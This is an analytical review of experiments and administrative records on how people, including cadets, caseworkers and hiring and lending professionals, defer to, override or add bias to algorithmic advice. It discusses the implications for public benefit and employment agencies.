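*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a task with right answers to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

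Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was correct or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include the rounds in which the algorithm was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex and several other differences. Even these rates understate deference, because some people had already given the wrong answer and could not switch to it.

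Kahn and her co-authors also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. This can't all be algorithm aversion. About half the rounds had correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject it nearly 90% of the time. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so correct advice must usually have agreed with their first answer. The paper seems to count cadets as rejecting advice even when they kept a correct answer that the advice had confirmed. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower, and the comparison between the two kinds of error is unreliable.

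The difference between cadets and the public is more convincing, but the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI help cadets judge when to rely on it. But the public got only 52% right in practice, about the rate expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and received a little course credit.

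Knowledge of AI did not predict errors once the analysis controlled for people's group, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation. In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to algorithms, while those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for caseworkers could therefore do more harm than good, although nobody has tested this with caseworkers.

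The military task resembles only a small part of casework. Comparing a claimant's face with a passport photo is similar, since the evidence is on the screen and there is a definite answer. Deciding whether someone is fit for work is different, because the evidence may be scattered over a long file, some of it may conflict, and applying the rule takes judgment. The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a caseworker often sees a fraud flag before opening the file. The cadets' 8.3% is probably closer to a best case than to what a benefit office should expect.

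### Employment caseworkers in Fribourg

All these experiments used invented cases. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a field experiment in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered in 2013 and 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker estimated how long the jobseeker would be unemployed. In a random half of cases, the caseworker then saw an algorithm's prediction. The service wanted caseworkers to notice people at risk of long-term unemployment and give them more help early.

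Caseworkers changed their estimates after seeing the algorithm's predictions, but they put the extra effort into the wrong group, the jobseekers predicted to have a short spell of unemployment. Caseworkers became more likely to schedule a second meeting with them within a month, and these jobseekers left unemployment sooner. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

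Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers' fear of blame. Without a prediction, a supervisor can't easily tell whether a jobseeker stayed unemployed because the case was hard or because the caseworker did too little. If the algorithm predicted 60 days of unemployment, a jobseeker who is still unemployed after 120 looks like the caseworker's failure. The caseworker can avoid this by working harder on the cases of people predicted to find a job quickly.

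When caseworkers had no predictions, they did not put more effort into people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is decent evidence against the alternative explanation that they simply prefer easy cases, which make their results look good. It does not prove the blame theory, because the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. If the theory is right, holding officials accountable for results can distort how they use an algorithm even when they believe its predictions. Measuring only how often they agreed with the algorithm would not have revealed this distortion.

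### Why some experiments find deference and others do not

Studies disagree partly because they compare algorithmic advice with different things. When the alternative is human advice, the difference is often small. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from an algorithm and 6.1% after advice from an analyst, and they paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested than to which of the two it was. The Dutch teacher experiments did not find a preference for algorithms either. *Putting a human in the loop* is an exception, because its participants followed algorithms more closely than humans although the recommendations were almost identical. These participants also tended to favor algorithms to begin with, as 66% chose an algorithm over another person when they had to hand over the decision completely.

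Wrong advice can have a very large effect compared with no advice. Wrong suggestions led the Los Angeles caseworkers to miss half of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. This comparison is the most relevant one for an office about to give a chatbot to caseworkers who previously had no adviser.

How easily people can see that the advice is wrong probably matters even more. The Dutch respondents had a good written evaluation next to the low score, and the cadets had a picture of the aircraft and a guide to its features. Few people in either experiment followed advice that the evidence contradicted. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of complicated rules, and the wrong suggestions sounded plausible.

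Reviewers can follow a wrong suggestion even when they can see the evidence against it, if that evidence is hard to interpret. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

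The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Many offices create the same incentive without intending to, for example by requiring written reasons for an override but not for agreement. A heavy caseload should make this worse, but none of the experiments with caseworkers, police officers or cadets tested workload separately.

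Professional experience may reduce automation bias, but it does not remove it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find it used experts doing their own kind of work. Some researchers suspect that automation bias comes largely from bored participants, since people who want to finish quickly will accept whatever the computer suggests. But the radiologists were experts at a familiar task and the caseworkers answered questions from their own field, and both groups deferred a great deal.

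People also seem to defer less if they have to decide before seeing the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's prediction. Only a minority changed their minds. But they knew the program was right just 68% of the time, so deciding first may not be the reason. An agency that has officials decide first should expect them to ignore more good advice as well as more bad.

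Experience with a system that is usually right may also make people less careful. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have had this effect, but every participant started the same way, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more errors of this kind when automation had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

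*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a similar result from his own experiments. People came to rely more on assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or whether it would matter in an office. The result could also arise because people who are less able to spot errors rely more on the system from the start.

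The Los Angeles caseworkers showed no such drift. They agreed with the chatbot about as often at the end of the 45 questions as at the beginning. Those who had agreed more in the past were more likely to agree again, but this may only mean that some people are more inclined to agree than others. One sitting is also short compared with months of daily use. Spatola recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. Agencies could do this by periodically inserting a few known errors into the advice and counting how many the staff catch, as long as someone corrects the affected cases before they harm a claimant.

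## Experiments on whether reviewers correct or add discrimination

Algorithmic advice can be wrong more often for one group of people than for another. An official reviewing it might correct these errors, pass them on or add a bias of their own. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare how people decide with biased advice, with unbiased advice and with none. The Dutch teacher experiments had no group without advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment with all three groups and also recorded each reviewer's nationality.

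### Hiring and lending in Germany and Italy

The reviewers in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) were 1,411 hiring and banking professionals, about half in Germany and half in Italy. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted to pay them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, so they first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries as real applicants and gave them two tasks. The first task, which stood in for a job, was to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The second stood in for a loan. Applicants said how much they would repay a lender who had given them 100 points that then grew to 300. On average, they got 61 sums right and offered to repay 108 points.

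The researchers used these results to train two prediction models for each sector. Both models used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on the applicant's answers about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. To build the "fair" AI, the researchers first tried reweighting the training data, but they could not protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both. Removing them does not guarantee equal treatment, because other variables, such as income, can still carry information about gender. It also lowered the models' accuracy from about 91% to 85%. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so both figures may be too high.

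Reviewers stated how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred before they saw any applicants, so the AI could not have influenced their answers. Of the reviewers, 51% preferred men and 60% preferred Germans, and they tended to prefer their own nationality. They then saw a summary of their preferences, which may have encouraged some of them to act consistently and embarrassed others into hiding a preference.

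Each reviewer then chose between two applicants 12 times. Most pairs differed in gender or nationality but not both. Of the reviewers, 460 had no AI, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic AI. The researchers told reviewers which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. On average, hiring reviewers earned €6.00 from their choices and banking reviewers earned €4.40. Applicants received a bonus only if a reviewer chose them, so discrimination cost them a small amount of real money.

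### How reviewers used the advice

Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, reviewers chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often.

Reviewers also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them that one was built to discriminate. Reviewers who reported relying on the AI did not follow it more than other reviewers did. An agency that asks its staff whether a system is fair, or how much they rely on it, may therefore learn very little.

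Reviewers mostly earned less by ignoring the advice. If hiring reviewers with the generic AI had always followed it, they would have chosen applicants who got 65 sums right on average instead of 60. Lenders would have got back 120 points instead of 110. Reviewers without an AI did about as well as random choice would have, and those with an AI did no better. Ignoring the advice was algorithm aversion, but reviewers had little incentive to overcome it, because following the generic AI would have earned a hiring reviewer only about 85 cents more and a lender about 43 cents more.

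The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the study, describes the equal follow rates as a sign that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is true in that reviewers did not single out the discriminatory advice for rejection. But an office that applied the generic AI's grades automatically would probably have discriminated much more than these reviewers did. The reviewers blocked much of the AI's discrimination by ignoring most of its advice, but they also lost its useful predictions.

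The advice still changed who got chosen. Without an AI, reviewers picked the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike, a bias against men, even though slightly more than half of the reviewers had said they preferred men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI, while male reviewers who used the generic AI favoured men. The original 4-point advantage for women was significant only at the 5% level, so some of its disappearance could be due to chance.

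Nationality bias did not shrink in the same way. German reviewers remained biased against Italian applicants with the fair AI, and the generic AI made reviewers less likely to choose Italians. An AI that ignores nationality doesn't stop reviewers from considering nationality themselves, because it is still on the screen. Hiding it from them might have worked better, but the experiment did not test this.

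Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the reviewers, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If most officials think this way, they may be slow to correct discrimination by a system their own agency chose. But the 13 were volunteers and may not be typical.

### How strongly reviewers favoured their own nationality

For reviewers without an AI, the full report gives a regression estimate of the own-nationality effect. In a pair with one German and one Italian, sharing the reviewer's nationality raised an applicant's chance of selection by 3.5 percentage points above an even chance, and having the other nationality lowered it by 3.5 points. There was also a general tilt of 2.8 points toward Germans, which was not statistically significant. Together these imply the following rates for two applicants who are otherwise alike:

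| | German applicant chosen | Italian applicant chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **German reviewers** | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| **Italian reviewers** | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Applicants of both nationalities did 7 percentage points better with a reviewer from their own country (the match effect). The coefficient is easy to misread as an effect of 3.5 points, which is only the distance from an even chance. The p-value was below 0.001, which implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 3 to 11 points.

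The Italian reviewers chose almost evenly, but they may also have been biased. The same rates would appear if both groups favoured their own nationality equally and reviewers in general leaned slightly toward Germans.

Reviewers did not favour their own gender in this way. Sharing the applicant's gender made almost no difference to their choices, although women had been more likely than men to say they preferred female applicants. Affinity bias in one characteristic is therefore poor evidence of affinity bias in another, even among the same reviewers.

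Gaudeul and colleagues believe that the own-nationality bias was partly unconscious, because it remained after they accounted for reviewers' stated preferences. That is possible, but the stated preferences were rough ratings and were closely correlated with reviewers' nationality, so the remaining bias could reflect conscious preferences that the ratings missed.

Benefit officials would not necessarily show a match effect as large as the 7 points found in this task. The reviewers had to reject one applicant in every pair, knew little about either, and broke no rule by choosing the weaker one. An official who decides whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit has much less room for favouritism.

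### Whether advice amplified the reviewers' bias

Even a fair AI could in theory make discrimination worse. Gaudeul and colleagues take this argument from the economist T. A. Khan and illustrate it with two applicants. The woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man work of quality 6, but the reviewer hires a man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With a perfect AI, the reviewer sees that her advantage is only 1 and hires the man. Without the AI, the reviewer might overestimate her advantage and hire her. More accurate information would harm her by removing a mistake in her favor. It could also protect her. If her true quality were 9, a reviewer with a perfect AI would hire her, while a reviewer who was guessing might turn her down.

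The experiment did not find this kind of amplification. Reviewers who had stated a stronger preference for Italians or for women were more likely to choose them, but this relationship was about equally strong with no AI, the fair AI and the generic AI.

The team's conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says in its conclusion that reviewers overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Both statements can be true even if the advice affects every reviewer equally, though they sound like selective adherence.

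Suppose a reviewer's own preference raises the chance of choosing the preferred applicant by $a$ points above 50%. Suppose also that a recommendation raises the chance of choosing the recommended applicant by $b_1$ points when it agrees with the reviewer's preference and by $b_2$ points when it conflicts. The reviewer then follows the advice $50 + a + b_1$ percent of the time when the two agree and $50 - a + b_2$ percent of the time when they conflict. The gap is

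$$G = 2a + (b_1 - b_2)$$

With $a = 5$ and both $b_1$ and $b_2$ equal to 3, the reviewer follows 58% of the agreeable recommendations and 48% of the others. The advice raised both rates by 3 points, so the 10-point gap comes entirely from a preference that would have affected the choices anyway. Only the term in brackets measures selective adherence, and isolating it again requires a group that decides without advice.

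The Joint Research Centre's study had such a group, and its results suggest that $b_1$ and $b_2$ were similar. The study is therefore evidence that reviewers bring their own bias to AI advice, but not that the advice amplifies affinity bias.

The experiment does not rule out amplification either. The confidence interval for the own-nationality effect was wide, and a comparison between two groups of this size could miss a change of up to about 6 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. Khan's argument also requires reviewers to predict better with the AI than without it. These reviewers did not, so the experiment could hardly have detected the kind of harm he describes. The full report also contains some contrary signs, such as the generic AI's stronger effect on male reviewers than on female ones. The report is inconsistent about nationality, describing the generic AI as influencing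 Italians more in one passage and Germans more in another.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

Two earlier American experiments did find that people responded unequally to the same kind of advice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real criminal defendants, including their race, and predicted how likely they were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

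Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing predictions about the same defendant with and without it. If $c$ is the average prediction without the score, $t$ is the average with it and $r$ is the score, then

$$I = \frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

A value of 0 means that participants ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. If people predict a 30% risk on their own and 37% after seeing a score of 40%, the influence is 0.7.

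When the score was higher than the unaided prediction, it influenced participants more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, its influence was almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. The higher scores raised the predicted risk by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, so the difference in practice was smaller than the common description of a "26% stronger influence" makes it sound.

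Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30.0% of the time) than for white defendants (22.0%). But race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other details of the case. Participants raised their predictions for people with more previous arrests and convictions, which the score already included, and Black defendants had more of these on average. A benefits caseworker could make the same mistake by becoming more suspicious of a claimant because of missed appointments that the fraud score already includes. This would disadvantage groups with more missed appointments even if the caseworker ignored group membership.

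The score also reduced some errors. For defendants who neither missed court nor were arrested again, participants who saw the score wrongly predicted a high risk 14.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who did not see it. The relative improvement was similar for both races. An aid can therefore reduce errors for a disadvantaged group and still lead people to treat that group less favourably than they would if they used the advice in the same way for everyone.

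Green and Chen (2019) followed this with a larger experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, in which 1,156 people made predictions about defendants. The experiment tested five ways of presenting the score. In all five, scores higher than the unaided prediction influenced participants more when the defendant was Black, although the difference was significant in only three. With an ordinary score on the screen, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones.

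That gap is much larger than in the first experiment, perhaps partly because the measure is unstable. It divides by the distance between the score and the unaided prediction, so when the two are close, a small change in a participant's answer can make the result very large. A simpler measure is how far participants departed from the score. On average, they departed from it 2.3 percentage points further toward high risk for Black defendants than for white ones.

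Asking participants for their own prediction before showing them the score reduced this difference to 0.6 points. It also made their final predictions more accurate than simply showing the score did. Deciding first is therefore one of the more promising remedies. Telling participants the real outcome after each prediction increased the difference to 4.1 points. It also reduced accuracy, because many people began predicting risks of 0% or 100%.

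These experiments are better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch name test, because they included participants who saw no score. But like that test, they can't distinguish stereotype bias from affinity bias. Four-fifths of the participants in the first experiment were white, and the analysis did not compare them with the other participants.

The participants were also not judges. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* cites research by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges were consistently lenient toward defendants aged 23 and under, although risk scores treat youth as a strong predictor of rearrest. The judges may have thought that young people deserve another chance, which someone paid to predict rearrest has no reason to consider.

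### Hiring advice that favours one race

In the Joint Research Centre experiment, reviewers' own preferences still affected their decisions, largely because they paid so little attention to the AI. People deferred to the AI much more in a University of Washington experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people choose job candidates with recommendations from an AI that favours a particular race. People selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but chose candidates from the favoured group up to 90% of the time with the biased AI.

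*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites this result as evidence that people mirror the AI's preferences. However, the 90% figure is the highest rate, not the typical one. People who chose without AI showed no overall racial preference, so the advice introduced the discrimination rather than amplifying an existing average bias.

Wilson and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations could affect even people who thought them poor or unimportant. Similarly, the Joint Research Centre found that researchers could learn little about how reviewers used an AI from what the reviewers said about it.

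It is unclear why participants in the American experiment followed the advice so much more often than the German and Italian professionals did. The warning about discrimination cannot explain the difference, because the professionals who had the fair AI received no such warning and followed its advice no more often than the other professionals. Perhaps the candidates in the American experiment seemed about equally good, so participants had no preference of their own and found it easy to accept a recommendation. The professionals, by contrast, had just stated which ages, incomes and nationalities they preferred, and had seen a reminder of their answers on the screen.

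Where an agency should look for discrimination depends on how much of the system's advice its officials follow. If they follow nearly all of it, most discrimination will come from the system, and testing the system will catch it. If they follow little, testing the system will miss most discrimination, because it will come from the officials. The agency can tell which is the case only by comparing the final decisions with the advice.

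Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that developers have to reduce the bias in their systems and that users should not carry all the responsibility. The experiment supports this, since people who chose fairly on their own stopped doing so with a biased AI. But reviewers in Germany and Italy kept their nationality bias even with a fair AI, so better systems would solve only part of the problem.

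### Government loans and sentencing

Advice can also widen a gap between groups even when everyone treats equally risky people alike. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to estimate risks and make decisions, so they could test whether a risk score changes only how risky people think a case is or also how much weight they give to risk.

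In decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial, participants who saw a risk score reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Such a shift disadvantages a group with higher average risk even if participants apply the same standard to everyone. In decisions about government loans for home improvements, the score made participants more cautious at every level of perceived risk and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Their predictions also became more accurate, so an agency that measured only accuracy would have considered the score a success.

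Green and Chen also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The participants were public officials, and the experiment varied both the advice and the defendant's social class, which few of the other studies did. But it did not show whether the judges gave more weight to risk or changed their estimates of it.

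Much of this research concerns criminal justice, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) lists a series of experiments in which lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. None of the experiments described here asked officials to decide benefit claims. The home improvement loan task comes closest, because participants distributed public money to people who needed it, but the participants were members of the public and the loan records did not include race. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence on whether advice increases or reduces officials' bias toward a particular group in benefit decisions.

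## Records from employment services

Employment offices have used algorithms on jobseekers since the 1990s, and some keep records of what the algorithm recommended, what the caseworker decided and whether the person then found work. Researchers can use these records to check whether overriding the algorithm helps people find work, which they cannot do in experiments with invented cases. The decisions are mostly about coaching and training rather than payments, but many of these jobseekers live on unemployment benefit.

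Employment services use the systems for profiling. A model uses information such as age, education and work history to predict how long a jobseeker will stay unemployed, and a caseworker then decides what support to give. An office with limited programme places can offer them early to people who would otherwise be out of work for a long time. Rambjer (2025) reports in *Prediction versus Discretion* that roughly a third of OECD countries use such tools.

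A prediction of who will stay unemployed does not show who would benefit from help. Suppose a programme raises one person's chance of finding work from 20% to 22% and another's from 50% to 65%. The second person benefits more, even though the first has the greater need. A caseworker who gives the second person a place ahead of the first therefore has a good reason to override the algorithm. A fair test of overrides must measure both need and benefit.

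### How often Swedish caseworkers override

Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 caseworkers at the central offices of the Swedish Public Employment Service. Newly unemployed people register online, answer questions about themselves and book a remote meeting. An algorithm uses 26 items from their answers, official records and data on their postcode to score how likely they are to find work within six months. If the score is below a cutoff, the algorithm recommends a programme, which can be job search assistance from a private company or intensive support such as training or a language course. Otherwise it recommends independent search, which means looking for work mostly alone. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, talks to the jobseeker and then decides.

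The algorithm was not very accurate. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

Caseworkers overrode it in 13.5% of cases, counting only decisions that moved someone into or out of programmes altogether. The rate depended heavily on what the algorithm had recommended, as figures from a slightly larger version of the sample show:

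| Algorithm's recommendation | People | Caseworker chose independent search | Caseworker chose job search assistance | Caseworker chose intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent search** | 118,818 | 90.8% | 0% | 9.2% |
| **Job search assistance** | 7,068 | 39.6% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| **Intensive support** | 5,477 | 73.7% | 0% | 26.3% |

An override rate of 13.5% sounds as though caseworkers mostly deferred. But they would have agreed most of the time with an algorithm they had never seen, because both they and the algorithm sent about nine people in ten to search alone. If an algorithm recommends programmes for a share $a$ of people, and caseworkers choose programmes for a share $d$ without regard to the recommendation, they will disagree in a share

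$$v = a(1-d) + (1-a)d$$

of cases. Here $a$ is 9.6% and $d$ is 12.7%, so $v$ is about 20%. Caseworkers who ignored the algorithm and picked people for programmes at random would have had an override rate of 20%, not very far above the real one.

Comparing people near the cutoff gives more direct evidence. Those who score just below and just above it are almost identical but get different recommendations. If the recommendation influenced caseworkers, the share of people they sent to search alone should jump there. Rambjer found no jump, and caseworkers overrode about 70% of the recommendations just below the cutoff. The recommendation apparently made no difference in these borderline cases. Caseworkers may still have followed it in clearer cases, where it is hard to tell whether they followed it or agreed with it anyway.

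The zeros in the job search assistance column arose because caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move anyone into it against the algorithm's recommendation, and most jobseekers had not been unemployed long enough to be eligible. They are not evidence that caseworkers always agreed with the algorithm about who did not need this kind of help.

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, and often the reason did not dispute the prediction. The most common reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job. Other people were ineligible because they sat on a company's board or already received help from an organisation funded by employers and unions. Sometimes caseworkers wrote that the person had a high chance of finding work. The employment rate for those people was 6.8 percentage points above the estimated average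 for all jobseekers searching alone, so the caseworkers seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked. When the reason was that the person had declined the programme, the employment rate was 32 percentage points below that average.

No single entry in the records gives the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer many of them. Rambjer generally counted people who started no programme within three months as sent to search for work alone. Some of them may have found a job before the programme their caseworker had chosen could begin. That would make the 73.7% in the last row too high.

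### Outcomes that nobody observed

To find out whether the overrides helped, Rambjer compared the caseworkers' decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The algorithm's decisions are easy to reconstruct because the records contain every score. If a caseworker sent 85% of jobseekers to search alone, the algorithm would have sent the 85% with the highest scores. Rambjer then counted how many of the people sent to search alone found full-time work within six months. A higher figure means that help was allocated more according to need, because more of the people left without it could manage on their own.

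The records cannot include every outcome needed to compare the caseworkers with the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm would have let a jobseeker search alone, but the caseworker put her on a programme and she found a job. Nobody knows whether she would have found one without the programme. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Leaving such people out of the comparison does not solve it, because caseworkers picked them for reasons that probably affect their chances. If caseworkers are good at spotting people who will struggle, the people they leave to search alone will do unusually well, and an algorithm tested only on those people will look better than it is.

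The booking system avoids this problem. Jobseekers choose a free time without knowing whom they will meet, and the office assigns the meetings to caseworkers in no systematic way. Rambjer's checks support treating this as as-if random assignment, since jobseekers' characteristics were almost unrelated to how readily their caseworker used programmes. Caseworkers therefore received similar jobseekers, but some sent only 71% of them to search alone while others sent 97%.

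Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed to study American bail decisions. It starts with everyone whose score is above a given cutoff. For each caseworker $j$, one calculates the share $R_j$ of these people sent to search alone and the share $M_j$ of those sent who found work. One then fits a line through the caseworkers,

$$M_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1(R_j - 1) + e_j$$

and extends it to $R_j = 1$. The value there, $\beta_0$, estimates how many would have found work if everyone above the cutoff had searched alone, as the algorithm would have had it. In an invented example, caseworkers who send 80% to search alone see 62% of them find work, and caseworkers who send 90% see 60%. The line reaches 58% at 100%, and that is the figure for the algorithm.

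This assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the range of caseworkers observed. Rambjer also calculated best and worst cases without that assumption, but they were too far apart to show whether the algorithm or the caseworkers did better.

When the same share of people searched alone, employment was 1.3 percentage points lower among those the caseworkers chose than among those the algorithm chose. Only 20% of caseworkers chose better than the algorithm. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the correction for small caseloads pulls every caseworker's result toward the average.

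Measured against random assignment, the agency's adjustment of the algorithm's cutoffs made the choices less needs-based by nearly as much as all the caseworkers' overrides did. The original algorithm beat random assignment by 2.8 points. The agency then made it easier for people who had been unemployed for longer to qualify, which reduced the advantage to 1.8 points. The caseworkers' overrides reduced it further, to about 0.5 points. (In one place the paper puts caseworkers 0.5 points below random assignment, but its other figures imply that they were above it.)

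Caseworkers may have been choosing people who would benefit rather than people in need. If they did this well, jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker with a high override rate should have done better overall, but they did slightly worse. The estimated share of all jobseekers who had full-time work within six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower at the average override rate than with no overrides. Within 12 months the estimated loss was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. People on a programme have less time to look for work, which may explain part of the early loss, although Rambjer attributes most of it to whom caseworkers chose. A long training course could also take more than a year to help people find work. The overrides probably didn't help in the first year, but it is much less clear that they did lasting harm.

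An agency could not have identified its better caseworkers from their override rates. Caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm overrode it in 12.2% of cases, and the rest in 13.9%. The two groups also had about the same amount of experience.

These results are for an algorithm that the Swedish service replaced in April 2023. According to the agency, the new algorithm is right 75% of the time. Caseworkers no longer need a committee's approval for any override.

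### Programme places for natives and immigrants

The algorithm recommended programmes much more often for immigrants than for natives. Caseworkers narrowed this gap, almost entirely by choosing programmes for more natives.

| | Natives | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm recommended a programme** | 6.6% | 16.1% |
| **Caseworker chose a programme** | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| **Override rate** | 12% | 18% |

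Immigrants had a lower average chance of finding work, which justifies some of the gap. Rambjer considers the division fair if each group's share in programmes is inversely proportional to its average chance of finding work without help. If natives' average chance is 1.2 times that of immigrants, immigrants should be in programmes 1.2 times as often as natives. By this standard, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants too often, with a bias of about 7 percentage points.

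Even a perfect algorithm could fail this standard. Suppose natives have an average chance of 60% and immigrants 50%, and that individual chances in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. An algorithm that predicted each person's chance correctly and recommended programmes for everyone below 30% would select 6.7% of natives and 15.9% of immigrants. These are almost exactly the Swedish figures, and the formula would again give a bias of about 7 points, because a modest difference in averages can produce a large difference in how many people fall below a low cutoff. The Swedish algorithm may have underestimated immigrants' chances, but the recommendation rates and average chances are not enough to show that it did.

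The overrides seem to have reduced natives' employment, by an estimated 1.6 percentage points or so at six months at the average override rate. The estimate for immigrants was a reduction of 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 3 points to a gain of 1, though Rambjer describes their employment as unaffected. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The estimates also include overrides in both directions, so they do not isolate the effect of giving natives extra places.

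The study can't establish whether the shift toward natives reflects affinity bias. Caseworkers in Sweden are presumably mostly natives, but the data on them cover only their experience, pay and office, so the study can't compare native caseworkers with immigrant ones. If the data also included caseworkers' country of birth, the booking system would allow a good test of the match effect. It's also unclear whether a place in a programme was a favour, since jobseekers who refuse one can lose benefits, and the natives' employment fell.

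Caseworkers who ignored origin could have produced the same shift, because any partly random decision brings the two groups' rates closer together. If they had followed the recommendation for 27% of people and chosen programmes for 15% of the rest regardless of background, they would have put 12.7% of natives and 15.3% of immigrants into programmes, exactly as in the table. Their override rates would have been about 14% for natives and 19% for immigrants, close to the real figures.

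The algorithm recommended programmes slightly more often for women (9.7%) than for men (8.4%), but caseworkers chose them more often for men (14.3%) than for women (12.3%). Randomness could have closed this gap but not reversed it, so caseworkers must have responded to gender itself or to something that differs between men and women, such as their occupations.

### Swiss trials with and without predictions

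Swedish caseworkers always saw a recommendation, so the records do not show what they would have decided without one. Two Swiss trials do show this, because they randomized where caseworkers had access to predictions.

In the Fribourg experiment, caseworkers saw the predicted length of unemployment on a coloured "barometer" in the treated half of cases. Arni and Körtner compared caseworkers' first estimates with new ones made about three months later, using the 1,174 of 3,183 jobseekers who had both. Caseworkers revised their estimates whether or not they had seen the barometer, and seeing it made only a small difference. By then they had watched the jobseeker look for work for months, which may have influenced them more than a prediction from the first meeting.

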